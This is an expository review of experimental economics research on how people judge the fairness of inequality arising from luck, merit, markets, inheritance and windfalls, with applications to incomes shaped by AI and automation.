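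These answers make it harder to predict how automation would change opinion. In much of the world, people already doubt that hard work explains who is rich, so learning that machines and shares now produce most income would tell them little new. The news should matter most to meritocrats who still think the rich earned their money. The change in a country's opinion could therefore range from large to almost none, depending on how many such people live there.

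### What the spectators know about merit

In the merit treatment, spectators learned only that one worker had been more productive, not by how much or whether she had tried harder, practised more or simply been quicker. Almås and colleagues acknowledge that these details may matter and call for research on how people understand merit. They have also classified ability in different ways. The 2020 presentation lists inborn ability as a background factor, along with luck and family, while the 2022 review groups it with hard work as a source related to merit.

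NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) describes a survey in which Björn Bartling and colleagues found that Americans accept more inequality from talent than from luck, even after accounting for whether respondents think people can control either one. If people cared only about control, that difference should have disappeared. People apparently reward output partly for its own sake. This helps defend a gifted founder's fortune more than an heir's, because the heir's talent did not produce the money.

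An heir's dividends also differ from a laboratory lottery prize because they come through a market, from property that someone once worked for or took a risk to get. A spectator who equalises incomes after a coin toss might not redistribute such income. Experiments on market luck and unequal opportunities come closer to this case, but the basic spectator design does not test it.

### Small stakes and the wording of the choice

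People may be more willing to move $3 between strangers than to move half of someone's salary. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested redistribution with much higher stakes. Some respondents set monthly earnings of between $500 and $5,700, knowing that their choice might apply to a real person, while others answered the same questions hypothetically. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that people answer such questions sincerely even when no money depends on them. Most respondents took intermediate positions, and fewer were strict egalitarians or libertarians. The three fairness views may therefore be the ends and middle of a range rather than three separate groups.

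Another artificial feature is that the workers never learned what they had provisionally received, whereas real high earners know their income, plan around it and resent losing it. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators and told some of them that the workers already knew the lottery result, which made virtually no difference. However, knowing about $6 for a short time is still very different from having built a family's life around a fortune.

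The wording of the choice seems to matter more. Telle and Tjøtta asked 206 American spectators to divide $4 between two workers who had both chosen a lottery over a certain $1.40. About half of the spectators typed the amount to transfer, and 12% of them typed zero. The rest first had to select "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and 38% of them chose not to redistribute. Accepted inequality was 0.42 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, although both groups could have reached the same outcomes. This difference is almost as large as the increase in Norway when performance replaced luck.

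The extra button may have given people a comfortable way to avoid a difficult choice, or it may have reminded them of a rule against taking a stranger's money. Some spectators wrote that they had no right to interfere. The number of libertarians in a study may therefore depend on how easy it is to do nothing. In the 60-country experiment, the first option was to leave the money as it was. The wording of the options is unlikely to explain the difference between the luck and merit treatments, because spectators in both saw the same options, but it gives more reason to doubt the exact share of libertarians in any country.

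Estimates for the United States vary widely. Harrs and Sterba, who classified each person from two choices, found that 5% of their American sample were libertarians, compared with 29% in the earlier experiment. They classified 12% as egalitarians, and 33% fitted none of the three definitions. When they used the older method and only each person's first choice, the libertarian and egalitarian shares rose by three to four percentage points, so the method explains little of the difference.

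### From two workers to a whole society

Spectators' choices predict some of their political views. In the United States and Norway, people who fully agreed that society should equalise incomes accepted about 0.19 less inequality in the experiment than people who fully disagreed. In the follow-up, 73% of Americans and 68% of Norwegians said that their view of a fair income distribution was very or moderately important to how they voted, though people may exaggerate how much their principles influence their votes.

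Harrs and Sterba argue that average accepted inequality is a poor measure for studying how fairness views relate to political views. A strict meritocrat accepts a gap of 1 in the merit treatment and 0 in the luck treatment, so her score depends only on which treatment the researchers assign her. In their simulations, the relationship between accepted inequality and policy views shrinks to zero as the share of meritocrats grows. Earlier studies could therefore have found a weak correlation even if fairness views and political views are strongly connected.

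In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* (2026), Fehr and Wu credit the spectator design with documenting how views differ between cultures, but object that it usually involves only two people, whereas a tax changes the incomes of millions. Studies that show participants a whole income distribution find that many focus mostly on the very poor, the very rich and people just above or below themselves. People also see inequality among their co-workers, or among those with the same education, as considerably more unfair than inequality in the country as a whole. A spectator who splits money equally between two online workers may therefore care much less about how much a distant billionaire has.

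Fehr and Wu also point out that removing self-interest isolates people's principles but hides how much they would sacrifice for them. A shareholder might sincerely think that dividends are undeserved and still vote against taxing them. But when an experiment gives participants a stake, it is unclear whether someone who keeps more than an equal share cares little about fairness or has adopted a view of fairness that suits her.

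Their last objection is that fairness views seem to change with experience, while researchers usually treat each person's view as fixed and count how many people hold it. This bears directly on whether people would find new justifications for inequality. In studies that Almås and colleagues review, people who had been unemployed became less willing to recognise that others had earned their money, and people who lost a tournament later gave more to losers in similar situations. A randomised trial in the United States found that children who attended pre-school at ages three and four were more egalitarian over two years later. Most Norwegian children are egalitarians in fifth grade and meritocrats from seventh grade onwards, though nobody knows how much of that change comes from school.

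Almost all participants in these experiments grew up in societies where most adults work for a living. Their choices show how people with today's principles react when chance rather than performance decides one small payment, but not which principles people would hold after years in an economy where performance no longer decided most incomes. Fehr and Wu recommend combining experiments with field data and evidence from differences between institutions to observe changes in these principles as they happen.

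## Experiments in which luck works through markets, choices and other people's work

In the experiments described so far, spectators could see a lottery pick the winner. Luck in a real economy is harder to spot because it is usually mixed with something people like to reward. An engineer may grow rich because her field happened to boom, but she also does useful work. A child may inherit money that a parent worked hard for. Economists have adapted the spectator experiment to cases like these, and in most of the adapted versions people accept more inequality than they do after a simple lottery.

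### Skills that happen to be in demand

In *Market Luck*, Yusof and Sartor (2025) created a small market in which chance decided whose skill was worth money. Each worker used a key to turn ten strings of letters into digits, so effort was equal. Some workers received a key that produced odd digits, and others received one that produced even digits.

The researchers then paired an "odd" worker with an "even" worker and matched the pair at random with a buyer. The buyer had already chosen to work with one kind of number. She paid $6 for the digits she needed and earned $8 by using them, a profit of $2. She had no use for the other worker's digits, so that worker earned no bonus. A spectator who knew all this could divide the $6 differently.

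Yusof and Sartor compared this market luck with a coin toss and with a contest that the more productive worker won. Americans accepted inequality of 0.23 after the coin toss, 0.34 in the market and 0.48 after the contest. The increase from the coin toss to the market was 45% of the increase from the coin toss to the contest, although the workers had no more control over the buyer than over a coin.

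In Yusof and Sartor's model, the share of the money that a spectator considers fair for the better-paid worker is

½ + a × (difference in effort) + b × (market luck).

A strict meritocrat who rewards effort sets b to zero, so she splits the money equally between two people who have worked equally hard. The results imply that b is above zero for many Americans.

Two further treatments show why. In one, the researchers chose at random which kind of number the buyer would use, so the lucky worker no longer satisfied anyone's preference but still earned the buyer a profit. Accepted inequality was 0.09 higher than after the coin toss, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.11 increase in the full market. In the other, the third person received the digits for free and made no profit, though the random match still decided which worker got the $6. Accepted inequality fell back to the level of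 the coin toss. So spectators accepted more inequality in the market because the lucky worker's output made someone else better off. Their written explanations fit this. In the market treatment, 16.5% of explanations mentioned demand for the output or its usefulness, compared with 4.3% after the coin toss.

When asked about the market, 75% of spectators said both workers had been equally likely to earn the money, compared with 85% after the coin toss. Failing to recognise the randomness doesn't seem to explain the result, which held when Yusof and Sartor looked only at people who had recognised it.

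The effect was smaller in France, where market luck raised accepted inequality by 0.05, or 17%. In China the increase was 0.03, which could be due to chance. Chinese spectators already accepted more than twice as much inequality from a coin toss as Americans did, and even a performance contest raised that by only 0.06.

Yusof and Sartor also described more realistic cases to 801 Americans, who rated income gaps between similar workers from 0 (completely unfair) to 6 (completely fair). The average rating was 1.85 when a company lottery caused the gap and 5.42 when harder work did. It was 3.40 when market changes caused the gap, slightly on the fair side of the midpoint.

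People thought a pay gap between two workers was fairer when new technology or a change in consumer taste had raised one worker's pay than when automation, imports or immigration had cut the other's. They may particularly dislike losses, or they may have noticed that the worker whose pay rose had become more useful to someone. Describing the change as unexpected did not significantly affect their judgments. People could therefore see the same wage gap as fairer if they read that AI had raised engineers' pay than if they read that it had replaced clerks.

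### Advantages that multiply effort

Spectators in the market experiment knew that both workers had tried equally hard. Outside the laboratory people have to guess how hard others tried, and Preuss and colleagues studied how well they guess. The researchers had 2,400 workers encode short words for five minutes and compete in pairs for $5, with nothing for the loser. A sample of 1,170 Americans then chose how much of the $5 to move to the loser, without knowing how many words either worker had encoded.

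For some spectators, a coin toss decided the contest with a stated probability, and otherwise the worker who encoded more words won. For other spectators, the workers had unequal advantages due to luck. The researchers multiplied each worker's word count by a random number between 1 and 4, and the worker with the higher score won. A worker who encoded 20 words with a multiplier of 1.2 scored 24, and lost to someone who encoded 10 words with a multiplier of 3 and scored 30.

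To compare the two kinds of luck, Preuss and colleagues calculated the probability that the better worker had lost. A coin toss picks the wrong worker half the time, so a 46% chance that a coin toss decided the winner means a 23% chance that the better worker lost. The chance was also 23% if the winner's multiplier was 2.9 and the loser's was 2.4. Someone who cares only about rewarding the better worker should redistribute the same amount in both cases.

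Suppose she thinks the worse worker deserves 10% of the money and the better one 90%. If there is a probability p that the better worker lost, the loser's fair share is on average

(1 − p) × 10% + p × 90%.

This is 10% if performance alone decided, 28% if p is 23%, and 50% if the result was pure chance.

Spectators redistributed 27.6% of the money when luck could decide the winner directly and 23.4% when it worked through multipliers. The difference was largest when there was a 25–30% chance that the better worker had lost. In those cases, spectators gave the loser 34.5% if a coin toss might have decided the winner and 22.8% if the multipliers were unequal. When performance alone decided the winner, the two groups did not differ significantly.

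The main reason was that spectators underestimated small advantages. Most workers encoded a similar number of words, so even a slight boost put a worker ahead of many rivals. When one worker's multiplier was half a point higher than the opponent's, there was a roughly 20% chance that the better worker had lost. But spectators redistributed only about four percentage points more for each whole point of difference between the multipliers. They also treated multipliers of 2 and 1 like multipliers of 3 and 2, although having twice the opponent's multiplier is a bigger advantage than having one and a half times it.

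When Preuss and colleagues told spectators the probability that the winner had done better, most of the difference in how they treated the two kinds of luck disappeared. People had accepted the extra inequality largely because they could not tell how much luck had mattered. In the market experiment, by contrast, people knew that luck had decided everything and still accepted more inequality. Better information might reduce support for inequality that comes from hidden advantages, but would probably do less to change the minds of people who think useful output deserves a reward.

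Both teams found that choices in their more realistic treatments predicted political views better than choices after a coin toss. In Preuss and colleagues' data, the amount spectators redistributed under unequal multipliers was 45 to 62% more predictive of their overall political and social attitudes. Both teams suggest that their results help explain why Americans have not demanded more redistribution as inequality has grown. If so, coin-toss experiments overstate how much acceptance of inequality would fall if income stopped depending on effort.

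### Circumstances that discourage effort

Luck can also affect how hard people try. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether spectators take this into account. He hired workers to look up email addresses and used a lottery to set their pay at 50 or 10 cents per address. Workers who knew they would get 50 cents found 16.8 addresses on average, and those who knew they would get 10 cents found 5.0.

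Each of the 653 spectators judged pairs of workers, one at the high pay rate and one at the low rate. In one version, the workers learned their rates only after they had finished, so the lottery could not have influenced their effort. In the other, they knew their rates from the start. In both versions, spectators saw the same possible results, described in the same words, such as 35 addresses for the well-paid worker and 15 for the badly paid one.

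Without redistribution, those two workers would earn $17.50 and $1.50. A spectator who rewards the work actually done would give the badly paid worker 30% of the $19, or $5.70. But if the worker knew about the low rate, the spectator might instead base her share on how much she would have done for 50 cents an address. If she had responded like the average worker, she would have found about 50 addresses, and her fair share would be 59%, or about $11.

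Spectators compensated the badly paid worker for the low rate itself but not for its effect on her effort. Averaged over seven such results, they gave her 44.1% of the money when neither worker had known the rates and 43.6% when both had. Without redistribution she would have received 31.9%. Andre combined three versions of the experiment, with 2,409 spectators, and estimated that the average correction for this effect was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.7.

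Ignorance does not explain this, because spectators guessed that the higher rate made people do 3.5 times as much work, close to the true figure of 3.3. Reminding them of the effect just before they chose made no difference. Certainty about the individual did matter. When Andre told spectators how much their particular worker would have done at the higher rate, many compensated her.

Even then, people disagreed about which principle is fair. Andre estimates that 40% of Americans reward the effort people actually make, while 28% would reward the effort they would have made in equal circumstances. Another 16% are libertarians and 15% are egalitarians. People can rarely know what someone would have done in different circumstances, so the 28% usually lack the evidence they want and judge by what they can see.

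The same pattern appeared in a realistic case about a black employee who does not work hard for a promotion because a racist boss would never grant it. 81% of respondents considered the circumstances unfair, but 96% considered the unequal outcome fair. People might similarly blame someone who never trained for a profession because she expected machines to take it over.

Luck can even decide who gets to work, as in an experiment by Puja Bhattacharya and Johanna Mollerstrom that Freyer and Guenther (2025) cite in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*. Spectators redistributed an amount about midway between what is typical when income depends on luck and when it depends on effort. They gave the lucky participants some credit for their work, although the others had no chance to work. If automation left only a few jobs, the people who held them might get similar credit.

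### Chosen risks and narrow wins

Freyer and Guenther cite *Just Luck*, a 2013 experiment by Alexander Cappelen, James Konow and others, among the evidence that people accept inequality more readily when it comes from a risk someone chose to take. The relevant feature is that gamblers are responsible for choosing to gamble, even though they have no control over the result. That responsibility is not decisive, however, because most participants in *Just Luck* still favoured some redistribution after the outcome was known.

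It is particularly unclear what the winner of a gamble deserves compared with a loser who took the same risk. The workers in Telle and Tjøtta's experiment had all chosen a lottery over a safe payment, so their choices were no reason to pay one more than another. American spectators still accepted more inequality than others had in Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden's study, where the workers had not chosen the lottery. This might reflect option luck, meaning luck in a risk people chose to take, but the wording of the options affected Telle and Tjøtta's results too much to be sure.

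Andre's literature review describes work by Cappelen and colleagues in which people treated even a choice between identical alternatives as if it had some merit. This is like giving someone some credit for finding money in one of two identical sealed envelopes, when she had no information to help her choose. If merely choosing is enough, many people could claim some responsibility for a windfall, including an employee who became rich because she once ticked a box to receive part of her pay in shares.

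Winner-take-all contests raise a related problem, because someone who does slightly better can earn far more. Andre cites two experiments in which small differences in merit justified large differences in reward. In Preuss and colleagues' contest, spectators gave the loser only 13.1% of the money when performance alone decided the winner. Workers encoded about 18 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. This implies that the loser in a typical pair did about 40% of the work, encoding roughly 15 words to the winner's 21.

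Spectators did not know these counts, so some may have imagined a wider margin. They could have hedged by giving the loser more, but they left most of the money with the winner. Knowing that the better worker had won was apparently enough to persuade them, even though they did not know the margin.

### Money that someone else earned

If a hard-working parent gives money to a child, taking it away seems unfair to the parent, but letting the child keep it seems unfair to children whose parents had nothing to give. Freyer and Guenther call this the dilemma of meritocracy. They studied a simple version in which people worked for a real-life friend.

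Each worker moved sliders on a screen and named a friend who would receive the earnings. The researchers paired the workers and divided $10 between their two friends, either at random or in proportion to how many tasks each worker had chosen to complete. In other treatments, the workers kept the money. The researchers then let 543 Americans redistribute the $10.

Freyer and Guenther model a meritocrat's decision as a weighted average of what is fair to the workers and what is fair to the friends. Suppose one worker completes 28 tasks and the other 12, so their friends receive $7 and $3. Leaving the money alone is fair to the workers, but since neither friend has done anything, giving each $5 is fair to the friends. A spectator who cared equally about both kinds of fairness would choose $6 and $4, halving the gap.

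Spectators closed only 8% of the gap on average, which would leave the friends with $6.84 and $3.16. They closed 5% when the workers had kept their own earnings and about 80% when the division was random. On a scale from luck to personal effort, their treatment of money earned by a friend was therefore 96% of the way to effort, much further than their treatment of market luck.

The relevant feature was that somebody had earned the money. Many spectators who noticed the dilemma wrote that neither friend was entitled to anything, so the decision should depend on the workers' claims. Spectators also redistributed less if they believed that workers strongly preferred their own friends to have the money. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that spectators were trying to respect the workers' wishes.

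Freyer and Guenther warn that their design is not tailored to inheritance, which involves much larger sums and lets the giver decide what to do with the money. Lu (2024), in *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, used a design closer to inheritance, recruiting Chinese university students together with a parent. All the students completed the same assignment. Their parents also did an assignment and received either 15 points or nothing, depending on a lottery or on their performance. A parent with 15 points could give 6 of them to the child. Large samples of American and Chinese spectators then redistributed the money between students who had received a gift and students who had not.

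Americans accepted less inequality from these gifts than from money the students had earned themselves. They accepted more inequality when the parent had earned the money through performance than when the parent had won it in a lottery. But they accepted slightly less when the parent had earned the money than when the student had won it in a lottery. In China, the aversion to gifts was weak, and it hardly mattered how the parents had got the money.

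Lu ran further treatments in which the gift was automatic, and the results were similar. Americans therefore seem to have objected mainly to some parents having money to give when others did not, and much less to the parents' decisions to give it.

The American results are hard to reconcile with Freyer and Guenther's, but the designs differ in two important ways. Both students in Lu's experiment had done the same assignment, so they had an obvious claim to equal pay, which the friends in Freyer and Guenther's experiment lacked because they had done nothing. Lu's rich parents also kept most of their own earnings, whereas Freyer and Guenther's workers had worked entirely for their friends. A spectator could therefore take a rich child's money without leaving the parent unrewarded.

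In another experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom, summarised by Lu, parents worked only for the beneficiary. Americans accepted more inequality from money that a parent had earned for a child than from the parent's own luck, but less than from the parent's own merit. This result falls between the other two and suggests that the details of the gift matter a great deal.

### Three AI fortunes

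An electrician who repairs cooling systems in data centres might see her pay rise from $60,000 to $180,000 for the same work because AI companies are competing for the few people who can do it. Like the lucky worker in Yusof and Sartor's market, she has a skill that a buyer happens to need and profits from. On that evidence, many Americans would think she deserves some of the raise, even if they knew she had not worked any harder.

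Her case differs from the experiment because she chose her trade and trained for it, whereas the workers in the experiment received their skill at random. Yusof and Sartor expect choice and training to make people more accepting of unequal pay. But the experiment also had no equivalent of the translator whose pay AI has cut from $60,000 to $20,000. People would probably find the gap between his pay and hers less fair if they considered his loss.

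The electrician also still works, and every lucky worker in the market experiment had produced the digits herself. Nobody has shown with this design that people would give the same credit to someone who merely owned a machine that produced them. If people reward usefulness to others, even without work, owners of robots could still defend their incomes by saying that they supply something valuable to buyers. A treatment in which workers received finished digits at random, and one of them found a buyer, would test this.

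An investor who put $50,000 into a small AI company in its first year might end up with $5 million. He took a risk that a friend who left the same amount in a savings account did not, so the evidence on chosen risk applies when comparing the two. Another friend who backed a similar company that failed made much the same choice but had worse luck. People who reward winners regardless of the margin might still say the investor picked the better company, even if the two companies had been nearly indistinguishable.

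The investor's claim is harder to defend when he is compared with someone who had no savings. Both workers in Telle and Tjøtta's experiment could take the gamble or the safe money, but she could do neither. The investor's savings worked more like a high multiplier in Preuss and colleagues' contest, because they greatly increased what he could gain from the same judgement. Observers would probably underestimate this advantage, and they might also treat her failure to invest as a choice, as Andre's spectators did with low effort. But neither Preuss and colleagues' experiment nor Andre's involved investing, and $5 million might make the role of luck more obvious than a $5 prize does.

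The investor could add that his money helped build something useful. This is more convincing if he funded the company directly, because the company receives nothing when he buys shares from another investor.

The third fortune belongs to an heir whose mother founded an AI company and left him $50 million in shares. If people reacted as they did in Freyer and Guenther's experiment, they would accept his fortune almost as readily as his mother's, provided they thought she had earned hers. If they reacted like Lu's American spectators, they would consider his inheritance about as unfair as a lottery prize.

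Lu's experiment is closer because it involves real parents who were themselves rich. But in a fully automated economy, the people without an inheritance would not be working either, so they would be more like the friends, who had done nothing, than the students, who had all completed the same assignment. They could no longer complain that the heir received more for equal work, though they could still say that he had done nothing to deserve a larger share.

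The gift did not grow in either experiment, so they don't test whether people would credit the mother with gains made after her death. Observers might also think that much of the original $50 million came from market luck. Lu's results suggest that Americans would then be less tolerant of the inheritance, while Chinese observers would care little about where the mother's money came from.

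## Laboratory windfalls and how winners explain success

Most of the people who divided money in the experiments above gained nothing from their choices, whereas rich people have a stake in how they judge their own incomes. They may simply want to keep the money, or they may come to believe they earned it. Economists have looked for both tendencies by letting participants win or earn money and then asking them to share it or explain how they got it.

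### Earned money and windfalls

In a dictator game, one participant, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who cannot refuse. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) starts from an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. Dictators still shared in about 40% of cases.

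Hoffman's dictators divided a windfall. When Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money first, the dictators gave away less. *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality* (Valero, 2021) lists several other dictator games with the same result. Groups also vote for less redistribution when the income came from work.

Dictators may share a windfall more readily than money they worked for because they consider it less their own. But the stranger also has a stronger claim to a windfall, since neither player worked for it, so a dictator could feel that the money is entirely hers and still think it fair to share. The experiments therefore show that work strengthens a person's claim against someone who did not work. It is less clear that people with a legal title to unearned income would part with it easily, because an heir who receives dividends every year does not face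 a stranger with an equal claim to them.

Success also usually depends on both work and luck. The economist Nattavudh Powdthavee and colleagues combined the two in an experiment with 1,986 people. Both players in a pair did a task, but luck determined whose performance counted towards winning. Winners who had performed better gave less to their partners. When the researchers made performance visible, winners gave significantly more to partners who had done about as well as they had. A successful founder may similarly remember her own long hours and know little about how long failed founders worked.

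### Success with a hidden cause

Deffains, Espinosa and Thoeni (2016), in *Political self-serving bias and redistribution*, tested whether people take credit for success they owe to an easy task. Participants in Strasbourg counted zeros and ones in rows of digits. Each had an equal chance of getting an easy or a hard version, and nobody learned which they had. The researchers then told them whether they had earned more or less than the median participant. In two of the four sessions, everyone with the easy version earned more than the median.

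Successful participants tended to credit their own effort, and unsuccessful ones tended to blame external factors. Most participants then decided how much money to move from a richer participant to a poorer one, with no effect on their own pay. In a 2015 draft of the article, Deffains and colleagues report that successful participants moved 30% of the available money and unsuccessful ones moved 44%.

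Participants also rated three rules for sharing the income from future tasks, knowing the tasks would be different. Success increased support for a meritocratic rule, which rewarded performance, and reduced support for equal division. It did not significantly change support for a libertarian rule, which let everyone keep whatever they ended up with, luck included. However, participants' own pay depended on the sharing rule, so some successful participants may have expected to do well again and favored the rule that would pay them most.

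The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether success made people less generous or failure made them more so. Cassar and Klein offer a better comparison in *A Matter of Perspective* (2017). They had 262 students in Zurich move sliders on a screen. In half of the pairs, the better performer won 25 Swiss francs and the other received 5. In the other half, a lottery decided who got which amount. Everyone knew which method had decided their own income. Most of the students then divided the 30 francs that another pair had received, once for a contest pair and once for a lottery pair.

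Students who had lost the contest gave other contest losers about CHF 4 to CHF 5.50 more than everyone else did. Students who had lost the lottery gave other lottery losers about CHF 2 to CHF 3 more. Winning apparently had no such effect, since winners of the contest or the lottery judged it much as people who had taken part in the other did.

Contest losers also put more weight on luck, answering between 1.2 and 1.7 points higher than the other groups on a scale from 1 (all effort) to 10 (all luck). Whether a student of a given ability won or lost depended on the opponent, so losing itself seems to have changed the belief. But the belief explains only part of the difference in generosity between contest losers and contest winners, which falls from about CHF 5.30 to CHF 4.10 when the belief is taken into account. Cassar and Klein attribute the rest to sympathy with fellow losers or hostility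 towards winners. Among lottery losers, 30% gave most of the money to the other lottery loser, leaving the original winner poorer. Beliefs about effort could not justify that choice, since the original outcome had been decided by lottery.

Blouin, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The meritocratic illusion*, found nearly the opposite. More than 400 participants at the University of Warwick added up numbers and entered a lottery. A computer then randomly picked one of the two to determine whether each person received £15 or £5. Participants proposed one tax on other people's high rewards from the addition task and another on those from the lottery, knowing they would never pay the rates they proposed. Lottery winners set the tax on addition-task rewards 21 percentage points lower than lottery losers did.

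In an online version with Americans, the difference was 14 points. It included observers who read the instructions but could not win anything. Winners chose a tax about 16 points lower than observers did, while losers chose about the same tax. This suggests winning changed people's views, although the estimate for losers is imprecise.

Blouin and colleagues also compared participants who had just reached the target in the addition task with those who had just missed it. The two groups had performed almost equally well, but the much higher pay for reaching the target led the first group to tax effort rewards over 30 points less than the second.

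These results probably differ from Cassar and Klein's because participants in the two studies knew different amounts about the cause of their success. Some Warwick participants learned only how much they had received, while others also learned whether the lottery or the addition task had decided the amount. Lottery winners who knew the lottery had decided it no longer favoured low taxes on effort rewards. Cassar and Klein's winners always knew the cause, so they had little opportunity to mistake luck for merit.

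Many people who grow rich could make that mistake. An investor whose AI shares rise a hundredfold cannot easily tell whether he chose them well or was lucky.

### A rigged card game

Mario Molina, Mauricio Bucca and Michael Macy tested what happens when the winner's advantage is easy to see. Molina and Bucca describe the experiment in TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played*. About 1,000 people played seven rounds of a two-player card game that involved almost no skill. Each player received nine cards per round, and the first to get rid of them all won the round. The player who won more rounds received a $5 bonus.

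Before each new round, the players had to swap one or two cards. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of this rule:

- In one version, the previous winner handed over the weakest cards and received the loser's strongest, so an early win made later wins more likely.
- In another, the previous winner gave up the strongest cards for the loser's weakest, which helped the loser catch up.
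- In the baseline version, the players swapped cards at random.

Winners were generally more likely than losers to call the outcome fair and to credit talent instead of luck. In a news story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Molina said that 60% of winners thought the game was fair, compared with 30% of losers, and that winners cited talent three times as often. The gap between winners and losers was largest when the players swapped cards at random.

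As the rules tilted further towards them, winners became less likely to call the outcome fair or to credit skill. According to ScienceDaily's *Win or lose* (2019), winners' belief that the game was fair fell faster than losers' did. Molina and Bucca call this the "Warren Buffett" effect, because it reminds them of American billionaires who ask for higher taxes on the rich. But even when the rules blatantly favoured them, winners were more likely than losers to call the outcome fair.

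The fall could reflect embarrassment at an obvious privilege, but honest reasoning would produce a similar fall. Suppose a player thinks she is equally likely to be good or average at the game. If good players win 70% of untilted games and average players win 50%, a win should raise her confidence that she is good from 50% to 58%. If tilted rules raise those rates to 95% and 90%, a win should raise her confidence only to 51%, because she would probably have won either way.

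This reasoning does not explain why winners still called the tilted game fairer than losers did, since both knew the rules. Winners may have judged the result by whether they liked it, or may have wanted to feel they deserved the bonus.

The tilted version resembles wealth that earns a return, because each win helps a player win the next. If owners reacted like these players, an heir who lived entirely on inherited shares would see his income as less fair than a founder would see his own, but fairer than people without shares would see it. Molina and Bucca urge caution about applying the game to real incomes. They speculate that the gap between winners and losers is wider in real life, where unequal opportunities are often hard to notice.

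### Money, self-image and honest inference

A saleswoman who receives a $50,000 bonus in a boom year might have any of three reasons for saying she earned it. She may want to keep the money and want an argument against taxing it. She may want to feel good at her job, whether or not anyone proposes a tax. Or she may be drawing a reasonable inference, since good salespeople get large bonuses more often than bad ones, so her bonus is some evidence of skill.

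These reasons predict different behavior. If she wants to keep the money, the prospect of a tax should strengthen her belief that she earned it. If she wants to feel competent, she should avoid evidence that she was lucky, even when believing it would cost her no money. If she is reasoning honestly, she should welcome good evidence and change her mind when it points to luck.

Valero designed an experiment to isolate the desire to keep money. In it, 380 students in Zurich spent 20 minutes counting how often the digit 1 appeared in grids of numbers. One person in each pair then received CHF 30 and the other nothing, depending either on who had solved more grids or on a lottery. Neither knew which method had been used. Each participant estimated the probability that the outcome had depended on work, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of a CHF 4 prize. The winner could then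 transfer up to CHF 15 to the loser.

Half the participants knew about the transfer before they made their estimates, and the other half found out afterwards. If people convince themselves that they earned their money so they can keep it with a clear conscience, winners who knew about the transfer should have given work more credit than winners who didn't.

In Valero's study, among participants who did not know about the transfer, winners estimated a 59% chance that work had decided the outcome, and losers estimated 46%. Winners who knew about the transfer estimated 60%, and the one-point difference between the two groups of winners could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 6 percentage points from knowing about the transfer, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

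The gap between winners and losers therefore needed no financial motive. Honest inference cannot fully account for it either. Let q be the probability that a winner gives herself of beating her partner at the counting task. Because work and luck were equally likely to decide the outcome, and the lottery gave each person an even chance, the probability she should assign to work is

q / (q + ½).

If she thinks she and her partner were equally likely to do better, q is ½ and she should answer 50%. If she is 72% sure that she did better, she should answer 59%, which may be reasonable for a student who counted unusually fast. But the chance that work had decided the outcome averaged 50% for both winners and losers, so accurate estimates would have averaged about 50% in each group. Winners as a group gave themselves too much credit, and losers blamed luck slightly too much.

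Valero attributes this to overconfidence or a desire for a positive self-image, but the experiment cannot separate the two. A student who has always done well at school might overrate herself at counting digits without any wish to feel superior.

Beliefs still mattered, since winners who gave more credit to work transferred less. In Valero's model, a winner calculates a fair transfer, which is half of the CHF 30 multiplied by the probability that luck decided, and then subtracts something for selfishness. A winner who thinks there is a 41% chance that luck decided would consider CHF 6.15 fair. Winners who had not known about the transfer in advance gave about CHF 4.20 on average.

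The shortfall may explain why the prospect of sharing had so little effect on beliefs. Winners could keep the money without justifying themselves to anyone, so they had little need for an excuse. A wealthy person who opposes a tax in public has to persuade other people, and may be more tempted to believe a convenient argument. Participants also knew how likely work and luck were to matter. Valero suggests that people might deceive themselves more for financial reasons if they had no information about the source of their income, because earlier research found more self-serving judgements in ambiguous situations.

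Blouin and colleagues tested whether people protect a flattering belief even when doing so loses them money. They used a logic puzzle called the Wason task. Participants saw a statement such as "if a participant becomes rich, they must have worked hard" and four cards that read, in effect, "rich", "poor", "hard-working" and "not hard-working". They had to choose which cards to turn over to test the statement. The correct choice is "rich" and "not hard-working", because only a rich person who did not work hard could disprove it. A correct answer could earn them £2.

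Participants who had convinced themselves that they deserved their success were less likely to solve the version of the problem that could disprove that belief. Because the mistake could lose them money, Blouin and colleagues conclude that participants were protecting a comfortable belief rather than their income. Alternatively, people may find it harder to look for exceptions to any belief they already hold, whether or not it flatters them.

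Offering people the truth about success is a more direct way to separate self-image from honest inference. *Misperceiving economic success* (Fehr and Vollmann, 2025) reports a large American survey experiment in which receiving a reward made people think success depended more on effort, and these beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. Successful people preferred not to learn the real reasons for success, though someone who only wanted an accurate picture would have no reason to avoid that information.

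None of these designs fully separates what people learn by doing a task from how they feel about winning or losing. Brun and Pogliano (2025), in *How Experiencing Unequal Opportunities Shapes Redistributive Preferences*, plan to separate the two by removing the prize. Spectators practise either an easy or a hard version of a counting task, with nothing to win, and then divide $6 between two workers who had different versions. If spectators who practised the hard version give more to the disadvantaged worker, the experience of difficulty will have changed their judgement without their having won or lost anything. The cause could still be sympathy as well as better information.

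People with a stake may also change their principle of fairness rather than their beliefs about luck. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele examined this in *Self-serving bias in redistribution choices* (2023), where dictators divided money they had earned with a partner. Those with an advantage kept more than those with a disadvantage, and the two groups differed both in their beliefs about performance and in which division they considered fair. Only the difference in fairness views significantly helped to explain how much they kept.

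This is replacement on a small scale. It matters for automation because evidence that income no longer comes from work can correct a false belief about effort but cannot by itself refute a principle. However, the dictators had all worked for the money, so their choices do not show which principle people would adopt if their income came only from what they owned.

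## Lottery prizes and other real windfalls

Rich people tend to oppose taxes on wealth more than poor people do. The reason may be their wealth, their schooling, their parents' politics or whatever made them rich. Lotteries help separate these explanations. Among people who win the same kind of prize in the same year, chance decides who gets $10,000 and who gets $500,000, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. If their political views later differ by more than chance would explain, the money must be the cause.

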